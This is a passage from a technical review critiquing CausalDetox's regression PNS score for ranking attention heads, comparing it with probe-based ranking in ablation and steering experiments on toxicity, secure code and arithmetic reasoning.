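A head scores high if its contribution varies a lot between texts, or if that contribution rises and falls together with the contribution of $C$. For example, take two heads with $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, so that the factor in front is 500. (The numbers are invented, and a real regression with about 160 coefficients would need far more than 100 texts.)

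| | Var(S) | Cov(S,T) | Score | Score without the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head A** | 0.04 | 0.01 | 30 | 20 |
| **Head B** | 0.05 | −0.02 | 5 | 25 |

Head B contributes more to the prediction than head A, but head A scores six times as high because its contribution varies with the contribution of $C$. This is odd for a method that is supposed to adjust for $C$, because confounding is most likely to explain a head's apparent effect when the head's contribution follows the topic and style of the text.

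Wang and Jordan usually drop the covariance term and keep only $\mathrm{Var}(S)$. They can do this because of a penalty they add to the quantity they maximize. They regress each feature on $C$, calculate $R^2$, the share of the feature's variance that $C$ explains, and add $\log(1 - R^2)$. The penalty is 0 for a feature unrelated to $C$, −0.7 when $R^2$ is 0.5, and −4.6 when $R^2$ is 0.99. They introduced it to enforce positivity, but it also makes the covariance close to zero. In the example, this would put head B first.

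Wang and colleagues describe no such penalty. Their ranking keeps the covariance term, and when they fine-tune the chosen heads to increase the same score, their only penalty is meant to preserve fluency. Omitting the penalty from the ranking is understandable, because Wang and Jordan use it to shape features they are still learning, while a trained model's heads are already fixed. One could still calculate $R^2$ for each head and exclude heads that $C$ almost fully explains, or rank the heads by $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ alone and see whether the order changes.

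Without such a check, the score may depend on how the regression arbitrarily divides a shared signal between the head and $C$. Suppose that $C$ contains an exact copy of a head's toxicity signal. The regression makes the same predictions whether it attributes the signal to the head, to $C$, or to both equally. If the signal explains 15% of the variance in the label, the head's score is 75 when all of the signal is attributed to it, 56 when half is, and 0 when none is. Something close to this may well happen in practice, since many heads carry information about toxicity and a VAE that compresses all of them is likely to keep some of that information in its 32 numbers.

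### A close relative of the probe

In an ordinary least-squares regression, the errors are uncorrelated with both $S$ and $T$, so the variance of the label is the sum of $\mathrm{Var}(S)$, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$, $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)$ and $\sigma^2$. We can use this to rewrite the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{n}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sigma^2} - 1\right]$$

$\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the same for every head because the labels are the same, so the score depends on how well the regression predicts the label, which determines $\sigma^2$, and on how much of the prediction it attributes to $C$. If half of the texts are toxic, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is 0.25, and $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ must be 0.09 for head A and 0.14 for head B. Both regressions explain 60% of the variance in the label, so head A scores higher only because its regression attributes less to $C$.

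If we leave $C$ out of the regression, $T$ disappears and the score becomes

$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is now the share of the label's variance that the head alone explains. This always rises with $R^2$, so the ranking would be the same as that of a linear probe judged by $R^2$. The regression PNS score is thus a probe score with an adjustment for $C$. It can still pick different heads from Inference-Time Intervention, which leaves out $C$ and judges its classifiers by their accuracy on held-out texts. But any claim that the score is more causal than a probe has to rest on that adjustment.

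### Two approximations that conflict

Wang and Jordan derive the formula in an appendix by applying their bound to the linear model. For each text, they compare how well the model fits the label when the head has its recorded value and when it has its average value. This is a shortcut, because the bound calls for averaging the fit over the head's other values, not computing the fit at their average.

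The model assumes normally distributed errors, so each fit is an exponential. Let $a$ be the squared error with the recorded value, divided by $2\sigma^2$, and let $b$ be the same quantity with the average value. Apart from a constant factor and an average over $C$, the text contributes $e^{-a} - e^{-b}$ to the bound. Wang and Jordan then use the approximation $e^x \approx 1 + x$, which is accurate only when $x$ is close to 0, in two places:

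$$e^{-a} - e^{-b} \;\approx\; b - a = u, \qquad\qquad u \;\approx\; e^{\,u-1}$$

The first use of the approximation turns the difference of exponentials into a difference of squared errors. It requires $a$ and $b$ to be much smaller than 1, but the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, so $a$ is at least 1/2 on average. For a text whose error is two standard deviations, $a$ is 2, and the approximation replaces $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ with $-1$.

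The second use is needed because Wang and Jordan define the PNS of a dataset as the product of the PNS values of its texts. Approximating each factor by an exponential turns the product into a sum. This approximation is accurate only when $u$ is close to 1. The first approximation requires $a$ and $b$, and therefore $u$, to be close to 0, so the two cannot both be accurate for the same text.

For example, when the regression predicts a text's label exactly, with $S_i = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the correct difference is 0.18. The first approximation gives 0.20, but the second raises this to 0.45. The second approximation never gives a smaller number than the one it replaces, so the final formula is not a guaranteed lower bound on the true PNS.

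It isn't a probability either. Wang and Jordan give their formula as an approximation to log PNS plus a constant. Wang and colleagues leave out the constant and print an equals sign. The logarithm of a probability cannot be positive, and head A's score of 30 would mean a PNS of about ten trillion. The missing constant is

$$-n - \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

which is −77 in the example and would bring the total to −47. Even then, the result would come from probability densities, which can exceed 1, because the model treats a yes-or-no label as a continuous number. Wang and Jordan mention a softmax model for categorical labels, which would at least give probabilities, but the formula that Wang and colleagues use comes from the linear one.

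Omitting the constant doesn't change the ranking if $\sigma^2$ is the same for every head, but it can if each head's regression has its own $\sigma^2$. Suppose a third head has $\sigma^2 = 0.08$ and a bracket of 0.045, compared with head A's bracket of 0.06. Its score without the constant is 28, slightly below head A's 30, but with the constants its total is −37, well above head A's −47.

The score can still be useful for ranking heads, because it measures an aspect of each head's contribution to predicting the label. But it is not the probability that a head is necessary and sufficient (PNS), and a score twice as high does not mean a PNS twice as high. Doubling the number of texts also roughly doubles every score.

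### Can a VAE find the common causes?

The adjustment works only as well as the 32 numbers capture the confounders. Yixin Wang and David Blei introduced a similar use of factor models, the "deconfounder", in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), and statisticians have argued about it. Suppose we want to know how much each actor adds to a film's earnings. A film's genre may affect both the casting and the earnings. Because genre affects the casting of many actors, it influences which actors appear together, and a factor model may recover it from the cast lists. The method cannot recover a confounder that affects only one actor, so Wang and Blei assume that there are none. They also assume overlap, also called positivity.

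D'Amour's *Comment* (2019) accepts that shared confounders leave a pattern in the causes, but argues that a factor model cannot in general use that pattern to recover the correct causal effects. Different accounts of the confounding can fit the same data equally well, so choosing between them requires further assumptions that the data cannot test. Ogburn and colleagues similarly object in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) that a variable may explain all the correlations between the causes without accounting for the confounding. They accept that a factor model can work when it happens to capture the structure behind the confounding, such as groups of similar cases.

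Wang and Blei responded by stating their assumptions more precisely. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) requires that a single function of the observed causes determine every variable that could explain the correlations between them. This requirement is more demanding for some data than for others. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) proves that, in a linear model with noise, a factor model can pinpoint the hidden confounders only in the limit of infinitely many causes, and only if the confounders continue to have enough detectable effect on the causes as their number grows.

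Wang and Jordan avoid most of this dispute. They assume that nothing hidden affects both the image and its label, and they need $C$ only to define what it means to change one feature while leaving the design alone. CausalDetox instead calls $C$ a latent confounder and relies on it to remove the influence of topic, meaning and style. The objections to the deconfounder therefore apply more directly to CausalDetox than to Wang and Jordan's paper, from which it takes its formula.

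Attention heads raise a further difficulty because they affect one another. A head in layer 10, for example, reads what the heads in layers 1 to 9 have written. In their reply to critics of *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when some of the causes depend on others, as in a time series. If an early head sends a signal to a later one, their activations will be correlated, and the VAE may record the signal as part of $C$. Adjusting for $C$ then removes some of the effect that the early head has through the later one.

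The VAE may also miss important confounders. It is trained to reconstruct activations, so it keeps whatever varies most across the heads, whether or not that is related to toxicity. For example, if only one head out of 1,024 registers sarcasm, leaving sarcasm out hardly affects the reconstruction. If sarcastic texts are also more often toxic, that head will seem to contribute to toxicity even after the adjustment.

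Wang and colleagues checked that their 32 numbers stay stable when they encode held-out texts repeatedly, which tests reproducibility but does not show that the numbers contain the right information. It would be more informative to check whether the numbers predict known properties of the texts, such as topic, and whether the ranking stays the same with 16 or 64 numbers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the selected heads may differ from the true causes if the VAE fails to capture the confounders.

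### A label that no head can change

The label describes the input, so even a perfect estimate of $C$ would not give the PNS of a head for toxic output. For two of the three datasets, Wang and colleagues asked a language model, Vicuna-13B, to write a toxic and a polite version of each source sentence. The third dataset pairs toxic sentences with polite versions that people wrote. In all three, the label records whether a text is the toxic or the polite version. The researchers then run a second model, such as LLaMA-3-8B, on the texts and record the activations of its heads.

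The label exists before the second model reads the first word. An engineer can replace the activation of any head with any vector, and the text will still have the label it had before. In Pearl's notation, for every head and every replacement,

$$P(Y \mid do(z := \tilde z)) = P(Y)$$

The two interventional probabilities are therefore equal, and the true PNS is 0, since a head cannot be necessary or sufficient for something it cannot affect. A positive regression PNS score must come from the text's effect on the head.

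Wang and Jordan's setting differs because the image causes the label. They require annotators to label each image by what they see in it, not by what its maker intended. If someone painted the dog out of a picture, an annotator would no longer label it a dog. If the photographer had instead labeled the picture by its intended subject, painting out the dog would not change the label. The labels on the paraphrases are closer to the photographer's, because they record which version Vicuna-13B was asked to write.

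The score is therefore best understood as measuring how strongly a head encodes the toxicity of the text it reads. Wang and colleagues' wording sometimes fits this reading, as when they describe fine-tuning heads to become necessary and sufficient "for predicting toxicity". Elsewhere they describe the selected heads as causally responsible for toxic generation, which is a claim about the model's output. A model might use the same heads to recognize an insult and to write one, but that needs separate evidence. *COMPASS* makes the same distinction by reserving "causal" for heads whose altered activations change the answer the model generates.

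An advantage of the paired texts is that both versions of a sentence have the same topic, so a head that registers only the topic can't distinguish them. Pairing probably does more than the VAE to remove topic as a confounder, but it doesn't help with a head that encodes toxicity but doesn't influence the output. Setting a last-layer head's output matrix to zero would change neither its score nor a probe's accuracy.

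Labeling the model's own continuations would be better, because a head's activation can affect what the model writes next. This would still not be enough, since the unread head's adjusted estimate was 0.67 with output labels. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that take images and text as input, avoids this kind of confounding by intervening on the heads.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) estimate PNS in this way in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. They explain the predictions of networks that read graphs, such as a chat group with its members' hobbies and friendships. If the network predicts "sport lovers", they look for the set of members and links that is most necessary and sufficient for that prediction. They use essentially the same lower bound as Wang and Jordan, but their outcome is the network's prediction, so they can alter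 the graph, run the network again, and see whether the prediction changes. They need no factor model or adjustment for confounders because they control the input.

Wang and colleagues do not intervene in the same way because, they write, computing the exact PNS requires observing counterfactuals, "which is infeasible". This was true for Wang and Jordan, who could not ask annotators about images that did not exist, but an engineer can obtain a counted PNS for a language model with its randomness switched off. The obstacle is the amount of compute this takes. That is a good reason to want a score that needs less compute, but it does not make that score an estimate of the same quantity.

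Wang and colleagues say they do not claim full causal identification of the language model. They present PNS as a principled criterion for selecting components, based on the assumption that a few latent factors explain what the heads have in common, and they point to an experiment in which they ablated the selected heads. This claim is much weaker than the one in their abstract, that the method isolates heads that are necessary and sufficient for toxicity. It is also easier to defend, because a selection criterion can work well even if its derivation does not hold. Researchers can test whether this one works by ablating or steering the heads it selects and measuring how the model's output changes.

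## Experiments that compare the rankings

One way to compare two rankings is to take the same number of top heads from each, intervene on both sets in the same way, and measure how the model's output changes. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare rankings by regression PNS score and by probe accuracy. Three other studies compared heads that separate two classes well with heads chosen in other ways, but none used a PNS score.

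### Removing the top-ranked heads

Wang and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaMA-3-8B by each score and ablated progressively more heads from the top of each ranking, without any steering. The model continued texts based on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic statements. The Detoxify classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

| Heads removed | Toxicity, PNS ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, PNS ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
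|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 0.2499 | 13.01 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.2327 | 0.2443 | 12.94 | 18.95 |
| 12 | 0.2250 | 0.2577 | 14.01 | 17.88 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 0.2372 | 15.40 | 16.18 |
| 36 | 0.2088 | 0.2392 | 16.09 | 30.53 |

With the PNS ranking, toxicity fell at every step, by 16.4% in total. With the probe ranking, it rose above the starting value at 12 heads and ended only 4.3% below it, while perplexity more than doubled. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PNS ranking avoids heads that are "merely predictive but intervention-unstable". They do not define the phrase, but "predictive" presumably means that a probe can detect toxicity from the head, and "intervention-unstable" that removing the head damages the text without consistently lowering its toxicity.

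All four toxicity scores for the probe-ranked heads are within 0.013 of the unmodified model's. Removing these heads may have had almost no effect, with the differences due to noise, so "unstable" may not be the right word for them. The perplexity figures also look noisy. Removing six heads raised perplexity to 18.95, but removing those six and 18 others raised it only to 16.18. A language model that rated fluency from 0 to 2 gave the two 36-head conditions nearly the same score, 1.56 for the PNS ranking and 1.53 for the probe ranking, so the high perplexity may come from a few odd continuations.

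The table covers one model and one dataset, and it has no error estimates. In their main results, Wang and colleagues give the unmodified model's toxicity on the same dataset as 0.2499 ± 0.034, and the gap between the two rankings at 36 heads is smaller than that margin, at 0.030. Some of that variation would cancel out because both sets of heads were tested on the same prompts, but estimating how much would require results for each prompt. The steady fall is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each set contains the previous one, and a lucky result for the first six heads would carry over to all the later sets.

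There is no comparison with random heads either. Removing 36 random heads from the same layers might also lower toxicity, for instance by making the text vaguer.

Even if the figures are exact, 84% of the toxicity remained after all 36 heads were removed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that these heads are necessary for toxic text, although backup heads may have compensated. The average score is also not a PNS, but Wang and colleagues could have calculated the PNS of each set from the same runs if random sampling had been turned off.

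They also didn't test sufficiency. To do so, they could have copied the selected heads' activations from a toxic run into a polite one, or kept only those heads and ablated the rest. Steering the heads toward polite text tests only whether altered heads can suppress toxicity, not whether their normal activity is enough to produce it.

### Steering the top-ranked heads

In the main experiment in CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues steered the heads instead of removing them, using four models and three datasets. They chose heads and steering directions on one half of each dataset, measured toxicity on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Mean toxicity was lower with the PNS ranking than with the probe ranking in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the gap in points on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is the larger of the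 ± figures reported for the two rankings.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.52 (1.68) | 2.18 (1.81) | 1.45 (5.29) |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.49 (6.57) | 4.03 (2.09) | 1.05 (2.66) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.19 (0.47) | 2.35 (4.03) | 3.49 (3.39) |
| Qwen-7B | 2.07 (3.58) | 2.25 (3.71) | 5.34 (2.58) |

Steering probe-ranked heads lowered toxicity by 4.7 points on average and steering PNS-ranked heads lowered it by 7.3, an average gap of 2.5 points, so probe ranking achieved about two thirds of the reduction that PNS ranking did. In half of the combinations, the gap is smaller than the figure in brackets. PNS ranking did better in all 12 combinations, which is impressive, since a fair coin would come up heads 12 times in a row only once in 4,096 attempts. However, the combinations are not independent tests, because they share models, datasets and choices about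 settings.

Perplexity was lower with the PNS ranking in eight of the 12 combinations, and the fluency rating was at least as high in 11, so the lower toxicity didn't come from doing more damage to the text.

The choice of settings may have favored the PNS ranking. Wang and colleagues report results for several numbers of heads and steering strengths, but only for PNS-ranked heads. The probe ranking might also have improved with the same search. The largest gap between the rankings, 5.34 points for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, comes from the best of six PNS settings, which gave a toxicity of 38.1. One other setting did about as well, and the remaining four gave between 41.1 and 43.9, compared with 43.5 for the probe ranking. For Mistral-7B on the same dataset, steering ten PNS-ranked heads instead of five at the same strength would have given 30.6, worse than the probe ranking's 28.3. The main table's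 result for Vicuna-7B on ToxiGen matches a run with 36 heads, although the paper gives 18 as the number for that model. The 18-head run was slightly worse but still beat the probe ranking.

### The comparison with random heads

A smaller experiment also tests randomly chosen heads. Wang and colleagues steered 36 heads of LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen with their input-dependent method, using the 256 labeled examples most similar to each prompt. Toxicity was 0.2499 without steering, 0.2446 with random heads, 0.2041 with probe-ranked heads and 0.1728 with PNS-ranked heads. Perplexity was between 14.2 and 14.9 in all three steered conditions.

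This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of heads matters. It also counts in favor of probes, since the probe ranking achieved 59% of the reduction that the PNS ranking did, while random heads achieved 7%. But Wang and colleagues give only one figure for random heads, with no measure of spread, and do not say that they drew the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Kadir and Sonntag's random sets, which did match the layers, differed widely from one another.

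As printed, the steering formula gives a longer push to heads whose averages for toxic and polite text are farther apart, even when every head has the same strength setting. Many random heads probably have similar averages, so steering may have barely moved them. The PNS-ranked heads may also have received larger pushes than the probe-ranked ones. Ruling this out would require adjusting the strength until each set of heads changed the running sum by the same total amount.

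In a related control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the polite examples in the retrieved pairs, so that each toxic text was matched with the wrong polite one, and then averaged the differences. Toxicity returned to 0.2482, which they take as evidence that the matching matters. But an average of differences does not depend on the pairing. If the toxic values are 1 and 2 and the polite ones are 5 and 7, the average difference is 4.5 either way. The original method gives more weight to the most similar examples, so its vector need not be identical to the shuffled one. Still, the shuffled vector should be a reasonable steering direction, because a plain average over all the pairs lowered toxicity to 0.1829. The shuffled condition must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

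### Human ratings, a larger model and other results

Two of the paper's authors rated the toxicity of LLaMA-3-8B's continuations of 60 prompts, 20 from each dataset, without knowing which method had produced each continuation. The average rating, where 0 is clean and 1 is toxic, was 0.240 for the unsteered model, 0.203 for the probe ranking and 0.184 for the PNS ranking. With two raters and 60 continuations per method, the difference between the rankings is about two ratings out of 120. The raters agreed on 87% of the toxicity labels, but they would have agreed on about two thirds by chance, since most continuations were clean.

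The averages are hard to reproduce because the mean of 120 ratings of 0 or 1 must be a multiple of 1/120, and none of the three averages matches such a multiple, even when rounded. The instructions to the raters also mention 60 outputs, but 60 prompts and three methods would give 180. The ratings agree in direction with the classifier's scores, but they add little support for one ranking over the other.

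Wang and colleagues cite a test on Vicuna-13B as confirmation that CausalDetox works on larger models. Steering changed toxicity very little, from 0.2127 without it to between 0.2038 and 0.2151 under four settings. The best setting lowered toxicity by about 4% and the worst raised it by about 1%. The table labels the steered rows only "ITI (corrected)" and doesn't separate results for the PNS and probe rankings, so it can't show which ranking is better at this size.

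The paper's remaining experiments have no probe-ranked condition:

- The input-dependent method beat the fixed direction on ToxiGen when it used 36 heads and 256 similar examples (0.1728 compared with 0.1829), but did worse than the fixed direction with 64 or 128 examples.
- Fine-tuning 18 PNS-ranked heads to increase their scores lowered toxicity from 0.2499 to 0.2200 without steering. With 36 heads, the result was 0.2305, or 0.1689 when combined with steering.
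- Steering directions computed on ToxiGen worked about as well on the other two datasets as directions computed on those datasets. For LLaMA-3-8B with 36 heads, toxicity on Implicit Hate was 0.2163 instead of 0.2142.
- Steering 36 heads lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

The last result weakens the paper's suggestion that the selected heads are specific to toxicity. But without results from steering random or probe-ranked heads for comparison, it is unclear whether a loss of 4.7 points is large.

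### What could explain the advantage

If the PNS ranking picks better heads for steering, the adjustment for confounders may not be the reason. Without the common causes $C$, the regression PNS score is a probe score that uses $R^2$ instead of accuracy. Two heads that classify every text correctly have the same accuracy, but their $R^2$ can differ depending on how widely their activations differ between toxic and polite text. Such ties in accuracy may be common here, because it may well be easy to tell a rude sentence from its polite paraphrase.

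Wang and colleagues do not test the same regression without $C$. If that version picked equally good heads, the gain over probe accuracy would come from using a finer measure of readability, but if it did no better than probe accuracy, the gain would come from adjusting for $C$. The recorded activations are enough to compute both scores. The paper also doesn't report how many heads the PNS and probe rankings have in common.

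Wang and colleagues state that their method is 7 times faster than probing, but the times they report give a speedup of 4.5. Scoring the heads took 6 seconds, and fitting a probe to every head took 27. Both methods also need the recorded activations, which took about an hour to collect on one GPU, so saving 21 seconds makes little practical difference. Wang and colleagues expect the gap to widen in larger models because probing takes longer with more heads, but their method also fits one regression per head.

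### Probe ranks and ablation effects in secure code

A more direct way to compare two rankings is to score the same heads by both methods and check whether the scores agree. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which sometimes writes insecure programs, and covers five types of security flaw in Python code. The model wrote many programs, and an automatic code checker sorted them into safe and vulnerable ones, so the labels describe the model's own output, unlike those in CausalDetox.

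They trained a probe on each head to distinguish the two kinds of program. They then zeroed heads one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for a safe program $s$ over a vulnerable one $v$:

$$\Delta_h = \big[L_{-h}(s) - L_{-h}(v)\big] - \big[L(s) - L(v)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a program, and $L_{-h}$ is the same quantity with head $h$ zeroed. The researchers averaged $\Delta_h$ over many pairs of programs. A negative value means the head normally favors safe code.

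For every type of flaw, the correlation between a head's probe rank and its ablation effect was close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.023. The most influential head for each type had a probe rank between 64 and 249, so steering only the 32 heads with the best probes would have missed it.

The study ablated only the 256 of 1,024 heads with the highest probe accuracy. Restricting the range this way weakens a correlation. For example, height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If probe accuracy and ablation effect both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.30 across all the heads, the correlation within the top quarter would be only about 0.15. The results are therefore good evidence against a strong relationship across all the heads, but not against a weak one.

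The correlation also uses signed effects. Suppose probes rank influential heads highly, and half of these heads favor safe code and half favor vulnerable code. The positive and negative effects would cancel, and the correlation could be zero. Correlating probe rank with the size of the effect, ignoring its sign, would be a better test of whether probes find influential heads. The ranks of the most influential heads avoid this problem, but they cover only five heads. If probes ranked the 256 heads at random, all five would fall outside the top 63 about a quarter of the time.

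No head in the model reached a probe accuracy of 65% for path traversal flaws, so the order of the top 256 heads for that flaw type may have been mostly noise. For improper certificate validation flaws, 960 heads exceeded 65%.

### Safer code or working code

The researchers then steered the top heads from each ranking, using the difference between average activations on safe and vulnerable programs. The table gives the percentage of generated programs that had the flaw, followed by the percentage that did what the task required.

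| Type of flaw | Unsteered | Probe ranking | Ablation ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |

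Steering heads from the ablation ranking produced fewer flaws than steering heads from the probe ranking in all five cases. On average, 21% of programs had the flaw with the ablation ranking, compared with 33% with the probe ranking. But the ablation ranking also produced fewer correct programs, an average of 52% compared with 64%.

The study combines the two goals in one score by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share without the flaw. By this measure, the probe ranking did better on three types of flaw and the ablation ranking on two, and both averaged 42.2. So the ablation ranking was better for an engineer who cares only about security, but had no overall advantage for one who also needs working code.

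Part of the difference in flaws may come from how the researchers chose the settings. For each method, they tried various numbers of heads and steering strengths on the test questions and reported the combination with the best joint score. For cross-site scripting, the combination chosen for the probe-ranked heads used the weakest strength, which left the programs almost unchanged. A higher strength might have removed more flaws but made the programs somewhat less correct. Each type of flaw has only 51 or 70 test questions, so one program changes a percentage by up to two points. The gap for unsafe deserialization is two programs out of 51. The gap for cross-site scripting, nine flawed programs compared with 27, is much too large to be due to chance.

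*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* reports that a control with random heads produced null results, as expected, but gives no figures. The ablation ranking contains only heads that had already passed the probe screening, so the study also doesn't show what a ranking of all 1,024 heads would have achieved.

The researchers avoided the loss of working code by ranking heads a second time according to their effect on correctness, computing a second direction from correct and incorrect safe programs, and adding both directions at once. This raised the average joint score to 57.9, and the score was still 55.0 when they chose the settings on separate data. They did not try two directions on probe-ranked heads, so the improvement may be due to the second direction rather than how they chose the heads.

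### Predicting a head's effect on the next token

*COMPASS* ranks heads by how much steering them should change the model's next-token scores. The aim is for a model to solve mathematics problems more accurately when the prompt asks for a direct answer. The researchers ran the model on a set of problems, graded its answers, and calculated the direction $\theta_h$ from each head's average activation before wrong answers to its average before correct ones. They also recorded the first token of every answer. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total...", and wrong ones with a dollar sign.

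The score of head $h$ is

$$s_h = \big[W_U^{\top}(p_+ - p_-)\big] \cdot \big[W_O^{(h)}\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h\big]$$

The right-hand bracket is the vector that one unit of steering adds to the running sum. In the left-hand bracket, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the frequencies of first tokens before correct and wrong answers, and the matrix $W_U$ turns the final running sum into logits. A head scores high if steering it should raise the logits of tokens that tend to begin correct answers.

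Computing this score requires only recorded activations and the model's weights, with no intervention, even though the paper describes the selected heads as causal. Unlike probe accuracy, the score would be zero for a head whose output matrix is zero. But it counts only what the head adds directly to the logits and leaves out how later layers respond. The researchers found that it could not reliably compare heads at different depths, so they restricted the choice to a band of layers near the end of the model and steered the eight highest-scoring heads there.

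They compared these heads with the eight that had the most accurate probes. The table gives the accuracy without steering, with steering based on the probe ranking, and with steering based on the COMPASS ranking.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 / 73.8 / 83.7 | 81.0 / 68.7 / 85.7 | 42.4 / 23.6 / 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 / 71.9 / 89.8 | 81.0 / 44.3 / 90.7 | 55.2 / 30.6 / 77.8 |
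| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 / 22.3 / 88.0 | 74.7 / 64.0 / 79.3 | 68.4 / 30.3 / 79.8 |

COMPASS improved accuracy in all nine cases, while steering probe-ranked heads lowered it in eight. These gaps are far larger than in CausalDetox, but the comparison was not quite fair to the probes. The researchers tried strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations for the probe-ranked heads and reported the best result. A strength of zero would have matched the unsteered model, so where the best result was 30 or more points below that model, even the weakest strength tested was too strong. The large losses reflect excessive steering as well as a poor choice of heads.

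The probe-ranked heads could also come from any layer, whereas the COMPASS heads came only from the late band. The study doesn't test the heads with the best probes within that band, so its results don't separate the effect of the ranking method from the effect of the layers.

The paper compares the selected heads with random heads from the same band. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.0% of problems correctly with the selected heads, 41.1% with random ones and 40.8% without steering. (The unsteered figure differs slightly from the one in the main comparison.) Steering late heads is therefore not enough by itself, and choosing them by the score helps, though the gain over no steering is only about 21 problems out of 500. On GSM8K, where the gain was much larger, the paper reports no test with random heads, but its other results on that benchmark suggest that the selected heads have a real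 effect. Steering only the top head raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the direction at the selected heads lowered it to 46.8%.

In the paper's examples, steering made the model write a short derivation instead of answering immediately. On GSM8K, the average response from Llama-3.1-8B grew from 93 tokens to 143. The selected heads may therefore control how the model begins its answer more than whether its reasoning is correct. The method would still be useful to engineers, but only for tasks where a better first word improves the answer.

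### When steering no heads helps

A signal that can be read from a model may be useless for steering at every head. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which some of six given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The model writes out its search step by step and can mark a dead end and return to an earlier state. It solves about 71% of puzzles.

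Probes on the model's activations could predict whether the final answer would be correct. Near the end of the search, a randomly chosen success got a higher probe score than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues then steered up to 22 heads along three kinds of direction, but none consistently improved the answers. On 256 puzzles, the difference of averages corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones. The probes' weight vectors, applied to all 22 heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. A direction optimized directly to make correct answers more likely corrected five and spoiled three. The model would normally fail about 74 of these puzzles, so even the best result fixed only a small fraction of its mistakes.

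Nwadike and colleagues also compared steering the heads whose average activations differed most between correct and incorrect cases with steering randomly chosen heads. Neither choice gave a consistent improvement. This is only weak evidence against ranking heads by separation, because no ranking could have done well if steering didn't help with any head. The optimized direction also failed, which suggests that the obstacle was the method of adding a fixed vector, at least in this model. Steering the heads did affect the model's behavior, changing the length of the search and how often the model backtracked.

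The contrast with *COMPASS* may arise because the larger models were answering directly, so steering could help by making them work through the problem. The ChainSearch model already writes out its whole search, so steering can't help it in this way.

### Agreements and an experiment nobody has run

All four studies found cases in which heads with a readable signal were poor places to intervene, but they differed on how poor. Steering probe-ranked heads usually lowered accuracy in *COMPASS*, had no reliable benefit in ChainSearch, and clearly reduced toxicity in CausalDetox. In the study of secure code, it cut unsafe deserialization from 64.7% to 23.5% but barely affected cross-site scripting. The effect evidently depends on the task and the strength of steering as well as on the ranking.

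None of the studies compared the regression PNS score with the effect of ablating individual heads, which would be the most direct test of whether the score measures what its name implies. An engineer could run this test by picking 100 of the 1,024 heads at random, ablating each on 500 prompts, and calculating its PNS from counts of the results. That would take 50,000 runs in addition to those without ablation. Random selection would avoid the narrowed range in the secure-code study, and 100 heads are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3. The same counts could be used to test the regression PNS score, the version without $C$, and probe accuracy. If the version without $C$ predicted the counts as well as the full score did, there would be no reason to train the VAE.

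A steering comparison needs more care because several other things have to be equal. For each ranking, the engineer should steer the same number of heads from the same layers, make the same total change to the running sum, and try the same number of settings on prompts that the final test doesn't use.
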